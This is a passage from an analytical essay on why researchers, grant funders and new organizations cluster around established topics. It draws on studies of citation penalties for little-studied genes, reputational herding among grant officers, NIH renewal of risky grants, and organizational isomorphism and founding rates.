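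Promotion decisions can strengthen researchers' attachment to an established topic. In *Beetles*, Akerlof and Michaillat (2017) show that false beliefs can survive indefinitely when tenured scientists decide who else gets tenure and slightly favour candidates who share their beliefs. Under such a system, a young researcher who doubts the prevailing approach still has a career reason to work on it.

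### When no news is good news

The kind of evidence a field produces also affects whether career-minded researchers stay together. In *Research Waves*, Baccara, Levy and Razin (2024) model researchers who choose when to join one of two fields and can never switch. Each researcher's reward depends on how likely others think the field is to be viable. Field A looks slightly better at the start, so the first to join choose A. Their research produces evidence about A, while people learn little about B.

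For example, suppose that approach A starts with a 55 percent chance of being viable and approach B with 50 percent. In some fields, the decisive news is bad, such as the discovery that a drug has a serious side effect. Suppose a flawed approach had a 50 percent chance of showing a problem by now. If A has shown none, its estimated chance of being viable rises to 71 percent. Everyone who joins A and finds no problem makes it look safer to the next person. Baccara and colleagues prove that all researchers join A and nobody explores B unless bad news arrives early enough.

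In other fields, researchers learn that an approach is viable from a breakthrough, and they grow more pessimistic the longer it goes without one. Suppose a viable approach would have had a 50 percent chance of producing a breakthrough by now, and A has produced none. The estimated probability that A is viable then drops to 38 percent. B now looks better than A, although nobody has learned anything about B, and a second group of researchers may eventually join it. Baccara and colleagues mention mRNA vaccines and neural networks as ideas that most scientists had given up on before a breakthrough showed that they worked.

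The same difference affects what funders can do. If the decisive news is bad, a grant can move the whole crowd from field A to field B but can't divide it between them. If the decisive news is a breakthrough, well-designed grants can make researchers more likely to explore both fields. Rewarding early entrants with the citations their field later receives makes exploring both less likely. A deadline such as a tenure decision may push patient researchers into the second field when they would otherwise have waited forever, but it makes research less diverse when researchers are less patient.

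### Why a funder might accept some crowding

If universities stopped rewarding citations and paid only for topics that turn out to matter, the result could be worse, according to a model by Lowery and colleagues. The funder in the model cannot see how hard anyone works. If it pays only when a significant topic matures, researchers have to work now for a reward that is distant and uncertain. They also benefit from others' efforts whether or not they work themselves, so some do no research. The rest may give up too, because a topic with few people on it takes longer to mature and is therefore less rewarding to work on, and in the worst case nobody does any research.

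Citations solve this problem by rewarding work as it is done. They also reward work on speculative topics. But when research is demanding enough, or there is a risk that everyone will give up, the funder does better to reward all research than to lose the promising work. In those cases, the best available contract includes some academic bubbles. Prizes for major discoveries could encourage more exploration, but they would also put more of the risk on the researchers who explore.

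This conclusion depends on which contracts the funder can use. Lowery and colleagues consider pay made up of a fixed amount, a share of output and a reward for status. Bad news about a topic is public in their model, so a funder that could stop rewarding work on the topic once the news arrived might get the research without the bubble. Real funders can do this to some extent by not renewing grants, but they do not control the citations and promotions that work on the topic brings.

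### Are busy genes simply important genes?

Researchers may choose a busy topic because they have sound evidence that it matters. High citation counts are not enough to show that career rewards drew them there, since important work should attract both researchers and citations. Showing that career rewards cause crowding requires a measure of a topic's importance that does not depend on how many people have studied it. *Research topic choice*, a literature review by Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), lists the causal mechanisms that connect topics with rewards among the open questions.

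Lowery and colleagues looked for such a measure in genetics. They collected 857,025 papers on human genes from 1980 to 2018 and treated each gene as a topic. They measured a gene's importance by counting the diseases linked to it in genome-wide association studies, which scan many people's DNA for variants that are more common in those with a disease. These studies cover the whole genome without first guessing which genes matter, so a gene's past popularity should not affect the result.

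Research was concentrated on a small number of genes, while many genes linked to disease received little attention. Lowery and colleagues cite scientists who had already noted this neglect, including Stoeger and colleagues (2018). Only 23 percent of papers were about little-studied genes, defined as those with fewer papers than the median gene when the new paper appeared.

They then compared papers from the same journal and year, on the same class of disease and by the same lead researcher, while holding the number of disease associations constant. Papers on little-studied genes received 0.2 fewer citations a year, about 7 percent of the average of 2.85. The full penalty may be larger if work on heavily studied genes also gets into better journals, because comparing papers within the same journal leaves out that advantage.

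The count of diseases is better than a count of papers, but it can miss good reasons to study a gene. It gives a mild condition the same weight as a fatal one. Genome-wide association studies also look at inherited variants, so they may understate the importance of a gene that does its damage when it mutates in a tumour. And some genes may be much easier to study, so researchers could reasonably choose a slightly less important gene that they can learn more about. Part of the 0.2 could reflect differences like these.

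### What the mouse genes show

To deal with this problem, Lowery and colleagues needed what economists call an instrument, which here means something that makes a gene busier without affecting citations in any other way. They used whether the gene has a mouse ortholog, a gene in mice that descends from the same ancestral gene. Scientists can experiment on the mouse gene, which gives them a reason to study the human one that need not reflect its importance for human disease.

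Papers on genes with a mouse ortholog were 1.47 percentage points less likely to be about a little-studied gene, and they received about 0.16 more citations a year. If having a mouse ortholog affects citations only by making a gene more widely studied, the whole difference in citations must come from the 1.47 percent of papers that changed category. Dividing 0.16 by 0.0147 gives a penalty of 11.0 citations a year for working on a little-studied gene. When Lowery and colleagues compared papers by the same lead researcher, the penalty was 6.9.

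These estimates are implausibly large for the typical citation penalty of leaving a busy topic. A paper can't receive fewer than zero citations, and the average paper receives only 2.85 a year. The method estimates the penalty only for papers whose gene would change category because of a mouse ortholog, but those papers would have to average at least 11 citations a year on busy genes for the larger estimate to be right. The smaller estimate is less precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 12.9, but even the bottom of that range is four times the penalty in the direct comparison.

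Having a mouse ortholog probably raises a gene's citations in ways unrelated to crowding. Scientists who can remove the gene from a mouse may produce stronger evidence, and mouse researchers may cite their work. A gene that both species have kept since their common ancestor may also have a more fundamental role than the number of human diseases linked to it suggests. If the true penalty were 0.2, crowding would explain only 0.003 of the 0.16 extra citations, and these other effects would have to explain the rest.

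Splitting genes into two categories at the median may also inflate the estimates. A mouse ortholog could make a gene considerably busier without moving it across the median, and the calculation would attribute the resulting citations to the few genes that did cross. The instrument passes the usual statistical test of whether it predicts crowding, but that test can't detect either problem. The direct comparison therefore gives a more believable size for the penalty, although it can't show that crowding causes the penalty.

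Lowery and colleagues predict from their model that researchers with less to gain from citations will choose less crowded topics. They found that senior researchers study less crowded genes, as do researchers in the laboratories of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They found weaker evidence of the same pattern for researchers outside the top ten universities. These findings support the model more directly than the citation penalty does, because a difference in citations need not affect which topics researchers choose.

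Other explanations are possible. Senior researchers may know more about neglected genes or have more money to develop tools for studying them. NIH may hire people who already prefer unusual topics. If junior researchers know less, they may also have better reasons to copy others, and an informational cascade would then produce a similar difference between junior and senior researchers.

Papers on crowded genes received more citations from clinical studies but fewer from company patents. The extra clinical citations could mean that crowded genes are more useful to medicine, or that clinical researchers follow the academic crowd. Patent citations average only 0.001 per paper per year, so they are a weak measure of the value of most research.

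### Does risky research pay?

If citations make busy topics safer, we would expect researchers to prefer safe projects within those topics too. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) examined this using about 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry. The study built a network that connects two chemicals if they have appeared in the same article. A new article could repeat a known connection, make a new connection between known chemicals, or introduce a new chemical.

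From 1983 to 2008, 85.8 percent of the connections in published articles were repeats, 12.4 percent were new connections between known chemicals, and 1.8 percent involved a new chemical. These proportions hardly changed, even though there were 22 times as many untried connections between known chemicals as known ones in 1983 and 188 times as many by 2008. Foster and colleagues argue that scientists did not take full advantage of this growing choice, even though most untried connections may be worthless. Their fitted model also indicates that scientists increasingly preferred known connections to new ones.

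Once published, novel articles received more citations. Articles with only repeated connections averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new connection averaged 11.00, and those with a new chemical averaged 12.90. But a project that never leads to an article receives no citations, so a project's expected citations are the average for its type multiplied by its chance of publication. To match a repeat project in expected citations, a project on a new connection needs a chance of publication at least 76 percent as high (8.38/11.00), and one on a new chemical needs a chance at least 65 percent as high. If repeat projects are published 90 percent of the time, those thresholds are 69 percent for a new connection and 59 percent for a new chemical.

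Foster and colleagues doubt that novel projects succeed so often, and conclude that scientists who want to maximize their citations should usually choose repeats. But their data include only published work, so they could not measure the failure rates this conclusion depends on. If novel projects fail as often as Foster and colleagues suspect, the puzzle is why scientists take as many risks as they do.

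Some scientists may pursue novel work as a gamble on exceptional recognition. Articles by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry contained a larger proportion of novel connections than other articles, as did the most cited articles. This fits the explanation but can't establish it, because scientists who have already won recognition have less to lose from failure. Their success may lead to risk-taking as well as result from it.

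Researchers can make new connections without leaving a busy field, so the extra citations for novelty need not conflict with the penalty for studying little-studied genes. Winners of the most elite prizes, including Nobel prizes, were especially likely to make new connections within an existing cluster of closely related chemicals. Foster and colleagues suggest that such work attracts attention from the community that already studies the cluster. Researchers may therefore do best by finding something new in a busy field, where many people are ready to cite it, which would encourage originality but not reduce crowding.

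The rewards for joining an established field may also be growing. *The gerontocracy of science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2026) found that citations are concentrated on a shrinking fraction of papers, and that the most cited papers keep their position for longer. The finding is about papers, not topics, but a newcomer with an unfamiliar topic may find it harder to get noticed if readers keep returning to the same work.

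### Telling careers from sound agreement

Researchers' reactions to new findings might separate these explanations, which a snapshot of who works on which gene can't do. Lowery and colleagues plan to study how crowding changed when the results of genome-wide association studies came out. Those results showed everyone at once that some neglected genes were connected with many diseases and some popular ones with few.

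If researchers crowded onto popular genes because they agreed that those genes were important, they should have moved once the evidence changed. The same is true if they were in an informational cascade, since good public evidence can break one. A move therefore wouldn't rule out either explanation, although a cascade could break after much weaker evidence than it would take to change researchers' agreement.

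If career incentives keep researchers on busy topics, junior researchers, who most need citations, should stay while others leave. That pattern would be good evidence for the incentives, because junior researchers have usually invested less in their current topic and should otherwise find it easier to switch. If junior and senior researchers all stayed, the cause would more likely be something that affects both, such as a lack of tools or grants for studying the neglected genes.

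## Do funders favour the familiar?

Researchers can leave a busy topic only if somebody will pay for work on another one. A funder should be able to bear the risk of such a move more easily than a researcher can, because it can spread its money over many projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) start from this argument in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* and credit it to the economists Arrow and Lind, who wrote about public investment in 1970.

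Suppose a safe project has a 90 percent chance of a result worth 1, and a risky project has a 10 percent chance of a result worth 20. The risky project is worth more on average (2.0 versus 0.9), but a researcher who chooses it will probably get no result. A funder that backs 100 risky projects can expect about ten successes. If the projects succeed or fail independently, there is only about a 2 percent chance that their results will be worth less in total than those of 100 safe projects.

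But if all 100 projects depend on the same method, they may all fail together, and the funder is no better protected than a single researcher. This could easily happen in a small field such as AI safety.

Funder risk aversion is a preference for projects likely to show some result over projects with a higher expected value but a greater chance of failure. Even so, funders shouldn't necessarily seek out risk. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, point out that prices in financial markets adjust until riskier investments offer higher returns, but science has no similar mechanism. A risky project may simply be a poor one. But failed research seldom does any harm, so a funder usually loses no more than the cost of the grant.

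A cautious funder won't necessarily favour crowded topics either, because staying with an old topic can be risky. Franzoni and Stephan describe James Allison, who kept working on one approach to cancer immunotherapy while clinicians were skeptical of the whole field and drug companies had lost interest. He later shared a Nobel Prize. Caution is more likely to cause crowding where busy topics have the best tools and the most earlier results, because applicants can then more easily show that a project will work.

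### Why funders might play safe

In *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, Franzoni and Veugelers (2025; revised January 2026) collect possible reasons for funders' caution, many of them still unproven. Public funders have to show politicians results, often within a few years, but breakthroughs tend to take longer. Panels usually judge proposals one at a time, so nobody considers how much risk the whole set of grants should carry, and the funder gives up the advantage of spreading risk across many projects.

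Scoring systems may also hide the potential value of a high-risk project. If a reviewer must give a project's impact a single score, a small chance of a breakthrough may score the same as a near-certain minor result. Franzoni and Veugelers also cite evidence that reviewers give a proposal's approach and methods about twice as much weight as its potential impact.

Even reviewers who welcome surprising results may turn down the proposals that would lead to them. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) compares reviews of proposals with reviews of finished work. Suppose a researcher thinks an idea has a 60 percent chance of being right, while everyone else puts it at 5 percent. She has a good chance of surprising her colleagues if she can test the idea without asking anyone, but if she needs a grant first, they will probably see a 95 percent chance of failure.

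Funders can stay cautious even without outside reviewers. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a National Science Foundation program that from 1990 to 2006 let its directors fund risky research without outside review. An evaluation found that the program was very successful at producing transformative science, yet the directors routinely used only a small part of the money available.

### Reputational herding, step by step

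Program directors have their own careers to consider. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models reputational herding, in which managers may copy one another and ignore good evidence of their own to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein had corporate and stock market investments in mind, but we can apply their model to grants.

Suppose Fiona and George work for different foundations and receive the same unusual proposal. The project is equally likely to be good or bad. Half of all grant officers are able, but nobody, including the officers themselves, knows which ones. An able officer's evidence is right 80 percent of the time, while a less able officer's evidence is no better than a coin toss. Fiona decides first, and George sees her decision. Everyone eventually learns whether the project was good, and employers then judge how able each officer is. The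 officers care only about that judgement.

Fiona's evidence is unfavourable, so she declines, but George's is favourable. As far as anyone knows, the two are equally reliable, so they cancel out and the project again has a 50 percent chance of being good.

If able officers make their mistakes independently, George gains nothing by copying Fiona. He is equally likely to be right whether or not he copies her. Whatever she did, employers will put the chance that he is able at 62 percent if his decision turns out right and 29 percent if it turns out wrong.

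Scharfstein and Stein instead assumed that able managers tend to receive similar evidence, so the same unpredictable event misleads them all. The opinions of less able managers are noise and differ at random, so agreement looks like a sign of ability. In the extreme case, two able officers always have the same evidence, so a disagreement proves that at least one is not able. The table shows the chance that George is able, as judged by employers who assume that both officers followed their evidence.

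| George's decision | If it proves right | If it proves wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Fiona's | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Opposite to Fiona's | 53% | 13% | 33% |

George does better to decline. If he is wrong, he gets less blame because Fiona was wrong too, and he would get less credit for being right alone than for being right with her. Employers who understand this incentive learn nothing from his decision, so they still give him a 50 percent chance of being able, compared with the 33 percent he could expect if he contradicted Fiona.

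His choice can waste a good opportunity. Suppose the project would gain 12 if it is good and lose 10 if it is bad. It is worth −2.3 on Fiona's evidence alone, so she is right to decline. It is worth 1 with George's evidence added, so he should fund it. In an informational cascade, George would ignore his evidence only if it could not change the best decision, but here he ignores evidence that would change it.

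Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, showed that reputational herding does not require able managers to have similar evidence. Scharfstein and Stein had concluded otherwise because they assumed that managers learn nothing about their own ability from their evidence. In our example, that assumption holds only if the project starts with exactly a 50 percent chance of being good.

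Suppose the project starts with a 45 percent chance of being good and able officers make independent mistakes. After Fiona declines, George's favourable evidence brings the chance back to 45 percent. He can expect employers to put his chance of being able at 47 percent if he declines and 43 percent if he funds the project, so he declines. The size of the possible gain does not matter to him, because employers judge only whether he was right. If the project gained 20 when good and lost 10 when bad, it would be worth 3.5 on average, and he would still turn it down.

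Herding is stronger when able people see similar evidence, because George then has a reason to agree even at 50-50 odds. Another model, in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, also predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated. It predicts less among people who already have a high reputation, because they are more confident in their own evidence and a bad outcome harms them less.

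These models fit a program officer who is known for particular grants better than they fit an anonymous reviewer. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, NIH destroys reviewers' individual scores to keep them confidential. An NIH reviewer who supports a strange proposal therefore takes little public risk, though other panel members may still judge the reviewer for it.

### What happened to risky NIH grants

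Azoulay and Greenblatt examined whether NIH penalises risky research when it decides which R01 grants to renew. These grants support most independent biomedical laboratories in the United States, and when one ends, its holder can compete for another cycle of funding. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 grant cycles from 1980 to 2015, held by 37,222 investigators. NIH renewed 45.2 percent of these cycles.

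They measured risk in four ways, using the papers from each grant. "Extreme tail outcomes" is the gap in citation rank between a grant's most cited and least cited papers. "Disruption" is high if later researchers cite one of the grant's papers without citing the work it was based on. "Pivoting" is the share of keyword pairs that the investigator had not used in the previous five years. "Standing out" is the share of keyword pairs that appear in no other funded proposal from the same NIH institute, review panel and year.

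They then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth. They adjusted for the investigator's age, degree, gender, past citations and past funding, and for the institution's NIH funding, the review panel and the year.

| Measure of risk | Drop in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Disruption | 11.1 | 24.4% |
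| Pivoting | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Standing out | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Standing out is the closest of these measures to herding, and it has the smallest penalty. The renewal rate was about 45 percent for the most conventional tenth of grants, 42 percent for those in the middle of the range, and 41 percent for the most unusual tenth. Two-thirds of the gap between the two extremes is a bonus for working on what the neighbours work on, and the rest is a penalty for being exceptionally different. The bonus is an even larger share of the gap for disruption, where the least disruptive grants account for 8.9 of the 11.1 points.

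The pattern appeared across NIH's institutes and changed little over time. Reviewers renewed grants less often when investigators had pivoted, and the gap was about the same even when the original proposal had announced the change of direction and reviewers had approved it.

Azoulay and Greenblatt give several reasons for regarding their estimates as lower bounds. They could study only projects that had already won a grant, and reviewers may have rejected the riskiest proposals by then. They also had to leave out grants that produced no papers, which probably include some of the boldest failures. Some investigators may never have sent their risky ideas to NIH because they expected rejection, and young researchers may have learned caution from mentors who depended on NIH money.

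These reasons concern how much of the penalty the data can capture, but they don't show that risk caused the lower renewal rates. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as correlations. An investigator who stands out may have found a neglected opportunity or a topic that others sensibly avoid. A wide gap between the best and worst papers may indicate ambition, or that some papers were weak. When Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the number and quality of publications, some penalties shrank.

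The data also don't show who applied for renewal. Most grant holders probably did, because the success rate among applicants in 2015 was close to the renewal rate among all grants in the study. The risk measures cover only the finished grant cycle, but reviewers also judged a plan for the next one. Azoulay and Greenblatt estimated that unmeasured differences between grants would have to matter more than the measured ones to explain away the results. That makes a purely accidental correlation less likely, but the correlation could still reflect either a dislike of risk or sound judgement about weak projects.

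### Evidence from other funders

Franzoni and Veugelers review studies, some of them their own, of several other funders. The European Research Council began in 2007, explicitly to fund "high gain/high risk" research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan found that applicants who had published highly novel work were less likely to win its grants. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants, except those at top institutions. Early-career applicants who failed then cut back on novel work, perhaps because they were preparing a safer proposal for the next round.

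Swiss and French programs meant to encourage new directions attracted more applications from scientists with a record of novel research. These scientists were less likely than other applicants to win funding in the Swiss program, and no more likely in the French ones. Franzoni and Veugelers also include a comparison of NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which a later section discusses.

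Applicants' records differ in many ways besides novelty, so an experiment at Harvard Medical School is a useful check. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 faculty members, who produced 2,130 evaluations. In the working-paper version, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Random assignment rules out the possibility that novel proposals happened to go to harsher reviewers, but not that they were worse proposals, since novelty itself wasn't assigned at random.

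The published version, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), reports that evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because specialists know more about what can go wrong. We would expect the opposite if reviewers simply favoured work like their own.

The best evidence on where in the process a penalty for novelty arises comes from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder whose reviewers score proposals independently before a panel meets to recommend winners. Feliciani and colleagues (2026), as described by Franzoni and Veugelers, studied ten years of its applications and found that individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same average score and budget in the same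 call. The average success rate was 21.4 percent, so the gap amounts to a 7 to 9 percent lower chance of winning.

A panel that seeks agreement could favour conventional proposals even if none of its members dislikes novelty. Suppose three reviewers each give a conventional proposal 6 out of 9, while an unconventional one gets 9, 6 and 3. The averages are equal, but only the unconventional proposal has a reviewer who opposes it. Azoulay and Greenblatt, citing a field experiment by Lane and colleagues, suggest that hearing criticism may lower reviewers' scores more than hearing praise raises them.

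Reputational herding would also fit, since panel members have to defend their opinions in front of colleagues. But the discussion might reveal flaws that individual reviewers missed. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how the rejected projects would have turned out.

### When novelty and disagreement help

Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that NIH renewed novel grants more often than others, by a margin about as large as the penalty for risk. They counted a pair of keywords as novel if it had first appeared in the medical literature within the previous three years. The penalty for risk remained after they accounted for novelty. An idea can be novel without being risky. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, the idea was novel and unpopular, but testing it was fairly straightforward.

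The timing of the review might help explain why novelty helped at NIH and hurt at Harvard. Harvard's evaluators saw only proposals, whereas reviewers at a renewal can see what the first grant achieved, and by then a new idea may have produced results.

A novel topic can also be fashionable. If fifty laboratories take up a new technique in the same year, their keyword pairs may all count as novel, but none of the laboratories stands out. A funder that rewards novelty and penalizes standing out could therefore encourage researchers to crowd into the latest topic. NIH seems to wait until ideas are a little older. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) describe a study in which Packalen and Bhattacharya dated the main idea in each of many biomedical papers. Since the 2000s, NIH has been most likely to support ideas of intermediate age (around seven to ten years old, according to Franzoni and Veugelers).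 This was not the case in the 1990s.

Scientists may mind disagreement among reviewers less than the panels they serve on do. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked 313 biomedical scientists with NIH grants to rank proposals for funding. Each scientist ranked four proposals at a time and saw 30 reviewers' scores for each one. The researchers invented the scores and assigned them at random, so the quality of the proposals could not explain any effect the scores had.

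A rise of one standard deviation in a proposal's average score made the scientists 18 percentage points more likely to choose it, from a baseline of 33 percent. A similar rise in the variance of its scores, with the average held constant, made them 1.8 points more likely to choose it. Their preference for disputed proposals was about a tenth as strong as their preference for high scores, and it did not extend to proposals whose reviewers had split into two opposing camps. Low scores did not count for more than high ones, which is evidence against the idea that a single critic has too much influence when scientists judge alone.

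Small preferences can matter near the funding line. In one comparison, two proposals had the same average score, but reviewers disagreed much more about one of them. Ranking by the average, as NIH does, would put both near the 50th percentile. Ranking by the scientists' preferences would put the disputed one at the 63rd and the other at the 44th. Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of proposals and found that about 5 percent of funding decisions would change. Scientists closer to a proposal's subject liked disagreement more, and using their preferences raised the figure to about 10 percent.

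Carson and colleagues also asked 250 other scientists to choose four of ten proposals, then told them the budget had shrunk to three. The scientists tended to drop a proposal with more disputed scores than the ones they kept. When the budget instead grew to five, they did not favour a disputed proposal for the extra place. A temporary shortage of money might therefore make a funder's grants more conventional, and a later increase in funding might not reverse the change.

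Despite this experiment's results, real reviewers may still be risk-averse. Only 9.2 percent of the scientists contacted completed it, and those who like unusual research may have been more willing to take part. Participants were also spending imaginary money in private, so they didn't have to persuade a panel or risk their reputations. But the results are consistent with those from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where reviewers did not penalize novelty until they met.

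### How large should the penalty be?

Funders may be right to penalise risky projects to some extent. Azoulay and Greenblatt mention that researchers may be too optimistic about their own projects, in which case a funder should discount what they promise. A bold project that failed can also look the same as a bad idea, since neither may lead to a publication, so a funder that renewed every failure would support a lot of poor work.

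Azoulay and Greenblatt examined where the penalty is largest to find out whether it is too large. They argue that a funder should tolerate risk most when it knows least about a project's value, because it can then learn the most from exploration. But the penalty was generally larger for new investigators than for others, and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. It was also larger in more novel research when they measured risk by pivoting or standing out, though they found no clear difference with the other two measures.

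This is suggestive, but a larger penalty for newcomers could be reasonable to the extent that the risk measures reflect weak results. Reviewers can weigh an established scientist's one disappointing cycle against decades of work. They have little besides a first grant by which to judge a newcomer, so they should give its results more weight.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that, among the grants NIH renewed, papers from the riskier ones received more citations in patents, whichever measure of risk they used. When they measured risk by extreme tail outcomes, however, the relationship reversed once they adjusted for productivity in the first grant cycle. They take the extra citations as a sign that risky projects had to meet a higher standard to be renewed.

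However, the same pattern can arise when the bar is equal. Suppose reviewers can tell exactly what each project is worth and renew everything worth at least 5. Half of the safe projects are worth 6 and half are worth 4, while half of the risky ones are worth 10 and half are worth nothing. The renewed risky projects will average 10 and the renewed safe ones 6, although both kinds faced the same bar. Detecting a higher bar for risky projects would require comparing the projects that only just won renewal, and patent citations would have to be a fair measure of their value. Franzoni and Veugelers accept that nobody yet knows whether funding more risky or novel proposals would produce more breakthroughs.

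## Why do new organizations resemble those that came before?

Like a researcher with a proposal, the founder of a new organization has to persuade funders. The founder also has to choose methods, staff and a legal form, and in these too, new organizations tend to resemble existing ones. Sociologists use the term isomorphism for the tendency of organizations in the same field to grow alike. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983; reprinted 2000), DiMaggio and Powell trace it to pressure from those an organization depends on, imitation under uncertainty, and shared professional training. They call it a paradox that rational people make their organizations more alike as they try to change them.

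Organizations may also grow alike because competition rewards whatever is most efficient. Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, distinguish this from the isomorphism that interested DiMaggio and Powell, in which organizations adopt a practice because others regard it as proper. As with clustering, the cause cannot be inferred from the resemblance alone.

### Money, imitation and training

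DiMaggio and Powell call it "coercive" isomorphism when outside pressure makes organizations alike, although the pressure can be informal. A government can punish organizations that break its rules, while a foundation may only need to fund one kind of group and not others. If this explains why new groups look alike, those that share a funder should resemble one another more than they resemble groups funded by others. They should also change when the funder's priorities do, while self-funded groups should not. If rejected applications are as uniform as the successful ones, founders may have adjusted their plans before applying. If they are much more varied, the funder has probably selected similar groups from a diverse pool.

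Imitation, or "mimetic" isomorphism, is most likely when goals are ambiguous or nobody is sure which methods work. Heugens and Lander describe three ways organizations choose what to imitate. They may copy the largest or most successful organizations, do what many others do, or adopt practices that seem to have worked elsewhere. Timing can help identify imitation, because a newcomer must have known about the organization it copied before making its own choices. Incidental details may be even better evidence. A group that borrows a famous organization's job titles and team structure along with its research agenda is probably copying, since evidence about the research problem would give it no reason to choose the same job titles.

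Shared training can make organizations alike, which is called "normative" isomorphism. People who studied the same subject in similar departments bring its standards to the organizations they run, and professional networks spread those standards faster. If training explains the resemblance, founders with the same training should build similar organizations even if they have different funders and have never seen each other's work. A founder from another profession should build something different, even with money from the same foundation. This pattern would not show that the founders were wrong to agree, because training can also pass on sound knowledge.

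Heugens and Lander combined the results of many quantitative studies of isomorphism. They found strong support for imitation but mixed support for coercive pressure and professional norms. The results may overstate how much organizations copy, because some studies test for imitation by measuring whether an organization is more likely to adopt a practice after many others have. An organization could adopt late without copying anyone if it was slower to respond to the same events.

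They also found that applying the same policies as others tended to bring symbolic benefits, such as a better reputation, but not substantive ones, such as lower costs or a higher stock market value. A founder could therefore have good reason to conform even when conforming doesn't improve the work.

### Learning from others or keeping up with them

*Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two categories. In information-based theories, firms follow others they think are better informed, as in an informational cascade. In rivalry-based theories, firms match their competitors to avoid falling behind or to limit the rivalry between them.

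Rivalry can make firms imitate a practice they all know is useless. Suppose two firms each earn 10. Either can add a feature that costs 2 and attracts customers worth 3 from the other firm, but does not increase total sales. If only one firm adds the feature, it earns 11 and its rival earns 7. The rival can then raise its earnings to 8 by adding the feature too. Both firms end up with 8, although they would have kept 10 if neither had added it. Two research groups competing for the same grant could behave this way if each adds a project mainly because the other has one.

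Lieberman and Asaba suggest that when uncertainty is high, firms tend to follow the most successful companies, which seem to know more about where the market is going. When uncertainty is low, they tend to match their direct competitors. A new group that imitates a distant but admired organization is therefore more likely to be looking for information, while one that responds to each move by its closest competitor is more likely to be protecting its position.

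The difference matters to a funder that wants to reduce copying. Publishing the evidence behind earlier choices could correct organizations that copy others because they mistakenly think those others have better information. It would not help the two firms in the example, which already know the feature is useless. A funder could help them by promising not to favour a firm for having the feature.

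### How existing organizations encourage new ones

Existing organizations affect new ones even when founders don't copy any particular one. The founders of an unfamiliar kind of organization must justify its purpose and design, and they may struggle to find people who know how to run it. As more organizations of that kind appear, they make it seem more normal and train people who could start others. But they also compete for money, staff and members, which eventually makes founding another one less attractive.

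Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, therefore predicted that the founding rate would rise and then fall as the number of organizations grew. This theory is called density dependence, where "density" is the number of organizations of a given kind. They tested it on national labor unions in the United States, using 479 foundings from 1836 to 1985. Their data included short-lived unions, without which they would have undercounted the early unions.

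They measured the time between successive foundings and estimated how it varied with the number of unions, recent foundings and outside conditions. In the version of their model that adjusts for immigration and historical period, the founding rate is proportional to N^0.423 × e^(−0.000021N²), where N is the number of existing unions. The first factor represents the encouragement that existing unions give to founders, and the second represents competition. The table uses this formula to compare the founding rate at different numbers of unions with the rate at ten.

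| Existing unions | Founding rate compared with ten unions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 2.15 |
| 150 | 1.96 |
| 211 | 1.43 |

The rate peaks at about 100 unions. At 211 unions, the most the country ever had, it is a third below the peak. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the data significantly better than one that only rises.

The number of unions founded the previous year had a separate effect on the founding rate. After a year with 15 foundings, the rate was 2.3 times as high as after a year with none, but it began to decline when the previous year had more than 15. Hannan and Freeman suggest that founders took a wave of new unions as a sign that the time was right, until the wave had used up the available organizers and money. But they admit that slowly changing conditions they had not measured could explain the effect. If such conditions made unions easier to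 start for several years, busy years would tend to follow one another even without imitation.

The same problem affects the main result to some extent. The number of unions had only one long rise before levelling off and declining, so nearly all the years with few unions were in the nineteenth century. Hannan and Freeman controlled for many economic measures, including wages, business failures and investment, and none of them removed the effect of density. This makes the result more credible, but these controls may miss gradual changes in politics or law.

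They also didn't measure legitimacy or competition directly, but inferred both from the number of unions. *Legitimation, competition and organizational death* (2004), a review of related research on the survival of organizations, identifies the lack of adequate measures of either as the main problem. For example, the early rise in foundings might have had little to do with whether people saw unions as normal, and more to do with the growing number of experienced organizers.

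It is also hard to say which organizations compete. Many unions recruited only one trade in one industry, so they could not all have wanted the same members. Hannan and Freeman separated craft unions, which organized particular occupations, from industrial unions, which organized everyone at a workplace, and found competition in only one direction. The founding rate of craft unions was 71 percent lower when there were 50 industrial unions than when there were none, but the number of craft unions had no clear effect on the founding of industrial ones. However, industrial unions multiplied mainly in the 1930s, so the data can't separate their effect on craft unions from that of other changes at the time.

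Density dependence implies that the first organization of a new kind in a research field helps later ones, though it may get no reward for doing so. Founders therefore have a reason to wait for somebody else to go first, and then to choose a form that funders already understand. Crowding depends on what one more organization would add. The founding rate instead reflects how easy and attractive it is to start one, so the peak of the curve does not indicate the best number of organizations.

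### Sensible investments in too many disk drives

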